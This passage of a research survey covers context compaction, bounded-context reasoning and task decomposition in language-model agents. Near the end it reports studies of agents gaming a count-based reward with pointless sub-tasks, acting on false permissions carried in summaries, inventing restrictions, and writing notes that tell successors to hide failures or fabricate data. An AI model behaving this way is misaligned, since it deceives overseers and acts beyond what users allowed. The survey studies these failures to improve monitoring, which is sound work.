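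A long history can also make an agent perform worse for a reason that has little to do with its content. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that a model tends to imitate its own earlier replies, and that it attends to them more as they accumulate. They tested Qwen3-8B in eight environments, including a maze, a web shop and several games. It scored an average of 54.4 with the full history, 68.8 with summaries, and 68.9 when a program simply deleted all but the latest round every 12 rounds. Deleting old rounds therefore accounts for the entire gain from summaries in these environments.

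### Confident mistakes and forgotten failures

On harder searches, a summary can make an agent answer too soon. Wan and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp, whose questions ask for facts that are hard to find on the web. They cleared the context every 12 rounds, with or without a summary, and counted the runs in which the agent answered before reaching the step limit.

| What remained after clearing | Answered early | Early answers correct | Overall score |
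|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 56.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary | 63.7% | 37.4% | 27.7% |
| The last six rounds | 30.9% | 61.0% | 29.3% |
| A summary and the last six rounds | 30.8% | 63.3% | 28.1% |

With only a summary to read, the agent gave an early wrong answer in about 40% of runs, compared with 13% when it had nothing to read. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summary mislead the agent when it has no original text to check them against. The overall score didn't fall, because the agent also gave more early answers that were right. Part of the drop in the accuracy of early answers may be harmless, if the agent was now answering hard questions that it would otherwise have left until the limit. But someone who trusts the agent's decision to stop would be wrong far more often. Keeping six rounds of original text was enough to remove the effect.

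Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in failed runs. The summary had presented something tentative as settled in 57% of the runs that ended early and 46% of those that used up their actions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* traced 35 failed runs to their causes. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted a tool output. The runs cover only ten scenarios, so the exact proportions mean little, but agents clearly do act on unsupported entries.

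The opposite error is to lose the record of what has already failed. A repository contains the edit that worked but not the ones the agent tried and undid, so Chen and colleagues list rejected alternatives among the things a coding summary still has to include. When a summary left out something critical, failed runs were 18 points more likely to repeat finished work.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) finds that agents with a summary already do worse on their first action, with about one extra blocked or failed action for every nine continuations. It appears to use the same 590 paired replays that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed in their paper on when compaction hurts.

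### Compaction in deployed agents

Su and colleagues describe how two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, handle long sessions. When the context reaches a fixed number of tokens, an extra model call summarizes it, and the agent continues from the summary. Context-Folding beat this method by a few points.

Su and colleagues cite an analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, in which only 7.8% of agent sessions triggered a summary. Those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all tokens, however, so long sessions make up a large part of these systems' work.

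In a very long session the agent summarizes more than once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the agent writes each new summary from text that includes the previous one, so a detail left out of one summary can't reappear in the next unless the agent finds it again. The agent must also decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next. Some developers try to limit the damage from bad entries. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Nous Research's Hermes agent begins every summary with a notice to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

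Current models vary a good deal in how well they write such summaries. Chen and colleagues tested twelve, using the same agent to finish every task of a given type. The completion rate was 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, 65.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 59.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.0% with the weakest, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect. The coding runs averaged only 8.8K tokens, which any of these models could have kept in full, and summarizing half of such a run at a tenth of its length leaves only a few hundred tokens.

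## Bounded steps compared with context-free steps

The argument from bounded contexts to short steps is roughly that, because a model solves contest problems about as well when it can see only a few thousand tokens of its reasoning at a time, each chunk is a step that needs little context. Hard problems would therefore divide into steps that workers could do without knowing the whole problem and that a supervisor could check one by one.

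The accuracy claim holds up fairly well, apart from the doubts about weak baselines. The claim that a chunk needs little context holds only if "little" is read loosely, because most Delethink chunks start from the whole question and about 4,000 tokens of unfinished thought. Each chunk ends when it reaches its token limit, and nobody writes an instruction for the next one. The process is less like a team of assistants than like one mathematician with a bad memory, who rereads the last ten pages of notes every morning and carries on.

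The mathematician also keeps their education, unlike the person in Ought's thought experiment who had never studied physics. Likewise, a reset deletes a model's recent reasoning but not the physics it learned in training. So bounded-context experiments don't test the more ambitious part of the idea, that many workers could piece together expertise that no single worker has time to acquire.

The fact that the chunks run in sequence matters less, because a long chain of self-contained steps would be slow but still fit the hypothesis. The hypothesis needs separate evidence that a worker can do a useful step without seeing the whole problem, and several other experiments come closer to testing that.

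### People working in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018, Ought ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each player had ten minutes with the problem, a shared document of notes, and the code so far. They then handed over to someone who had seen none of it. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems and solved four.

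The low number is hard to interpret because many chains may have ended too early. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans also note that the players had no practice at dividing up work, and they draw no firm conclusion about the hypothesis.

The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. Players couldn't understand both the problem and the code well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read, and made the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step. One problem about primes needed a fast primality test, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

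The relay is structured much like InftyThink, because every player saw the whole problem and inherited the previous player's notes. It tested bounded steps, but it went best when the players managed to create a context-free step. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) presents the relay as a way to see which strategies people invent when the software doesn't force them to work through recursive questions and answers. Ought's other application, Mosaic, did enforce that structure, and its users saw only their own sub-task.

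### Subquestions in fresh contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared both arrangements in 2023, with a language model as the worker. One of their example questions is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the strict version, the model first splits this into subquestions, such as how big an average Great Dane and an average pouch are. It answers each in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. It then reads all the answers and gives a final one. In a milder version, the model writes the same kind of subquestions and their answers in a single context.

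Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested these methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and also measured whether the model's answer really depended on its stated reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
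| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

High sensitivity to planted mistakes is good, since an answer that stays the same when someone corrupts the reasoning probably didn't come from that reasoning. The milder version shows most of the improvement on this measure too, so most of it comes from the question-and-answer format. Resistance to bias appears only with fresh contexts, because a worker that isn't given a user's hint at a wrong answer can't follow it.

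Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points compared with the same format in one context. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so the isolated version kept about a third of the benefit of chain of thought. The loss is real, but it was measured on short questions with an older model, of the same generation as Claude 1.3. Nobody had trained that model to split questions or to answer the pieces. The method was also only partly context-free, because the model that wrote the subquestions and combined the answers saw everything.

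### A million steps with a supplied plan

Two years later, a system called MAKER completed more than a million context-free steps without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

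A new call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, made each move. Each prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule. Under the rule, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not move that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with a different disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

To remove errors, the program keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

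1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model makes one mistake in a thousand moves, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. With k = 2, all the steps are right about 35% of the time, and with k = 3, about 99.9% of the time. MAKER used k = 3. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

The formula assumes that mistakes at each step are independent, which was nearly true. At one step, though, the model kept reading a peg from the wrong end and mistaking the bottom disk for the top one, so the vote took 18 rounds.

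MAKER's steps satisfy all three conditions. They need little reading, a stranger could do any one of them, and anyone can check the result. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan and the size of the steps, as they acknowledge, and they distinguish executing a plan from the insight needed to find one. They add that language models usually suggest the same strategy when asked, so the models could have produced the plan themselves. Still, the Towers of Hanoi has a known procedure with a tiny state, which a Turing machine could follow. The experiment shows that unreliable workers can execute a good decomposition almost perfectly, which Ought's relay players could not do. It offers little evidence on whether hard problems have such decompositions.

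In a smaller test in the same paper, the models decided how to break up the problem. One agent split a multiplication problem into two simpler tasks and specified how to combine their results, other agents voted on the split, and the process repeated on each task. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, the models had probably seen a decomposition for multiplication many times, since schoolchildren learn one.

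### Models trained to divide their own work

In 2026, several groups trained models to split problems themselves. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues had a model write at least three subproblems for a competition question, then solve the subproblems and the original question in one response. Training rewarded a set of subproblems if at least one solution based on it was correct.

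After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 46.1% on four benchmarks, against 37.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. That baseline is poor, because the model's score fell from 42.7% after the ordinary training. With harder training problems and longer limits, the gap was much smaller, at 51.3% against 49.9%.

When Liang and colleagues removed the minimum of three subproblems, the model stopped producing useful ones. When they rewarded only responses that worked through every subproblem in turn, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. They attribute the drop to the strict format. The subproblems may instead have worked as hints about where to look, and the model did better when it could ignore bad ones. Either way, the steps weren't context-free, because the original question stayed in the model's context throughout.

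*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) came much closer. Its agent can start a copy of itself with an instruction it writes. The copy returns only its result and works in a fresh context, whereas a branch in Context-Folding can still see the main thread. Copies can start further copies, and training rewards each one for its own sub-task. In one test, an agent also earned a bonus for the share of its copies that succeeded. When the researchers based the bonus on the number of successes instead, the agent learned to launch many easy, pointless sub-tasks, and its success rate collapsed.

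The largest gain was in a crafting game, where making one object requires making its parts first. The delegating agent succeeded on 88% of hard tasks and a single agent on 20%, although every task fit in the single agent's 256K-token context. Both had trained only on medium tasks, so the delegating agent was better at applying what it had learned to longer ones. Reading in small pieces evidently helped here, but the recipes already showed much of how to divide the work. For example, if a beehive needs planks, "make planks" is an obvious and self-contained instruction.

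Web research is a harder case because each search depends on what the last one found. On 50 questions from the DeepDive data set, the delegating agent got 40% right and the single agent 24%, a difference of only eight questions. On questions that both solved, the delegating agent took 121 steps to the single agent's 5 and was 18 times slower. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that it gained by spending more computation on the harder questions, so a single agent that worked as long might have done as well. They also note that most of the sub-tasks in their experiments were smaller versions of the original task. Much real work instead divides into different kinds of tasks, such as finding a source, checking it and writing a conclusion.

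Theory suggests that delegation can handle more computations than summaries can in contexts of the same size. With summaries, the context must grow with the memory a computation uses. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that, with recursive calls, a computation of T steps can run in contexts that hold the input and a number of extra tokens proportional to log T, however much memory it needs.

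In a simple version of the idea, a model must work out which symbol is in cell 12 of a Turing machine's tape after step 500. The answer depends on only a few cells after step 499, so the model passes the question of what each one holds to a fresh copy of itself, which does the same for step 498, and so on. Each copy needs only the input, a cell number and a step number, but the copies repeat each other's work. If every question leads to three more, going back 20 steps produces about 3.5 billion questions. Storing the answers avoids this repetition but requires a large memory outside the context. Every computation can therefore be divided into steps that need almost no context, so the hypothesis is interesting only if someone can find a division that is also practical.

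In the paper's experiments, small models learned how to divide problems by training on traces that a conventional program had written. One task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win on a 4 × 4 Go board. The task suits context-free steps well because each call needs only a board position and returns only "win" or "lose". On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the traces exactly, compared with 1.0% for a model that reasoned in one context and 5.6% for one that deleted finished work from a single context. On logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues repeated the original puzzle in every call, so those steps were bounded but not context-free.

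The table compares what a worker sees in these experiments, and where the division of the work came from.

| Experiment | What one worker sees | Source of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Delethink | The whole question and about 4,000 tokens of reasoning | A token limit |
| Ought's relay | The whole problem, notes and code | The players |
| Subquestions in fresh contexts | One subquestion | The model, after worked examples |
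| MAKER, Towers of Hanoi | A position, the last move and a rule | The researchers |
| Recursive agents, crafting | One object to make | The model, guided by recipes |
| Recursive agents, web research | An instruction from another copy | The model |
| Recursive model, Go | One board position | A conventional program |

The web research row is the closest to what Ought had in mind, but that test had only 50 questions, and delegation greatly increased the work.

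### An old disagreement

Alignment researchers argued about this long before these results. In a forum discussion from the time of Auto-GPT, an early attempt at an autonomous language-model agent, a sceptic distinguished good prompting from true factored cognition, where a separate process solves a sub-problem and passes the result back. The sceptic knew of no task on which true factored cognition did better than good prompting, except tasks contrived for the purpose. They expected developers to train models end to end on complicated tasks instead, and the reasoning to move from the visible text into the model.

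The other side thought that chain of thought, simple decompositions and human-style tool use already mattered a great deal. They conceded that more elaborate agents had added little so far, but expected this to change. They gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context would clearly improve performance by about as much as chain of thought does. They also expected end-to-end training to change what models could do only marginally, and to leave the steps understandable to people. A third participant brought up Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that did worse when its designers removed parts of the surrounding program.

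The sceptic could now cite reasoning models, which owe their progress to end-to-end training and normally keep everything in context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' result also supports the sceptic, as do the subproblems that Liang and colleagues' model tended to drop. Current models still don't divide work well by default. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a Qwen3.6 model used sub-agents only sporadically on long documents, and sometimes gave a sub-agent the exact question they had received.

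The other side could cite the crafting results, where hiding context raised success by 68 points, far more than chain of thought added in the 2023 study. MAKER would also support this side, though a sceptic could fairly call it contrived. Developers now build delegation into ordinary products too. For example, Claude Code and Codex can both start sub-agents with their own contexts.

The sceptic was probably right about the models of the time, and right that end-to-end training would matter a great deal. But Gandhi and colleagues' agent learned to delegate well through the same kind of training, which neither side had predicted. The newer evidence favours decomposition for tasks that divide naturally into parts. There is still no comparable gain from context-free steps in contest mathematics, where most of the bounded-context results come from.

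### What a supervisor can check

Alignment researchers wanted short steps mainly so that people could check them, and Ought also tested how well people could do this. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing only one step, without the review or the other steps. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, they caught some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

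A carried-over state seems easier to supervise because it is short and usually in plain English. A 512-token summary takes less than two minutes to read, but it may not be true. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested the accuracy of such summaries with two small open-weight models on office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. Partway through, the agent wrote a summary and lost its history, and a successor continued from the summary alone.

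In one run, someone approved a renaming and then withdrew the approval, but a sentence in the summary described the approval as conditional. The successor went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler. A supervisor could easily have understood the sentence, but would have needed the original record to find out that it was false.

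Such sentences were rare. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. These are probably underestimates, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a program flagged, and a human reader found more cases among the summaries the AI readers passed. In two sets of follow-up runs, removing the false permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Removing invented restrictions made no significant difference in the main planned test. Much of the problem came from a vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." A more precise line reduced invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

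Chu also cites reports from OpenAI about summaries that models wrote during reinforcement learning. Some included instructions for the successor to hide failures or to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for such instructions, and reports that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. The instructions are worrying, but OpenAI could find them by looking at the text, which is an advantage of written states.

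Omissions are harder to see. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that task scores barely changed when agents with million-token contexts had to summarize at 160K to 380K tokens. But in real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent that loses such instructions may do something the user explicitly forbade, such as disclosing private information. A state can therefore contain enough to finish the task but omit what a supervisor cares about most.

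Reinforcement learning on checked answers could make this worse, because it rewards a state only for helping the model reach the answer. Results from InftyThink+ hint at this, since training made the model do better with its own summaries than with another model's. The nearest direct evidence comes from training models to reason more briefly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that the shorter reasoning was mostly a worse guide to how the model would answer related questions. But except under very heavy compression, the reasoning revealed about as often as before that something in the prompt had biased the answer. Cao and Xie's summaries shrink the text by a factor of about eight, and nobody has measured whether that is heavy enough to hide such biases more often.

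A compressed solution that is useful to a model may not be useful to a person. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) tests compressed solutions by hiding the final answer and having the model derive it again from the short version. The paper cautions that a short version might pass by hinting at the answer, and that people might find the short version harder to follow. It leaves tests with human readers to future work.

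Bounded contexts do make reasoning easier to check, if supervisors keep the text that the model discards. In a single context, any of 30,000 earlier tokens may have influenced a step. In Delethink, the model can read only the question and about 8,000 tokens while writing a chunk, and a person can read that much in roughly 25 minutes. With written summaries, one reviewer per chunk could check that the reasoning follows from the state before it and that the new summary matches the reasoning. If every chunk passed, the whole chain would be sound, and nobody would have to read all of it. A careful reviewer would have caught both the withdrawn approval and the invented circumcentre in Cao and Xie's example, and would see far more than the participants in Ought's trial did. None of these studies had people check a chain of reasoning in this way.
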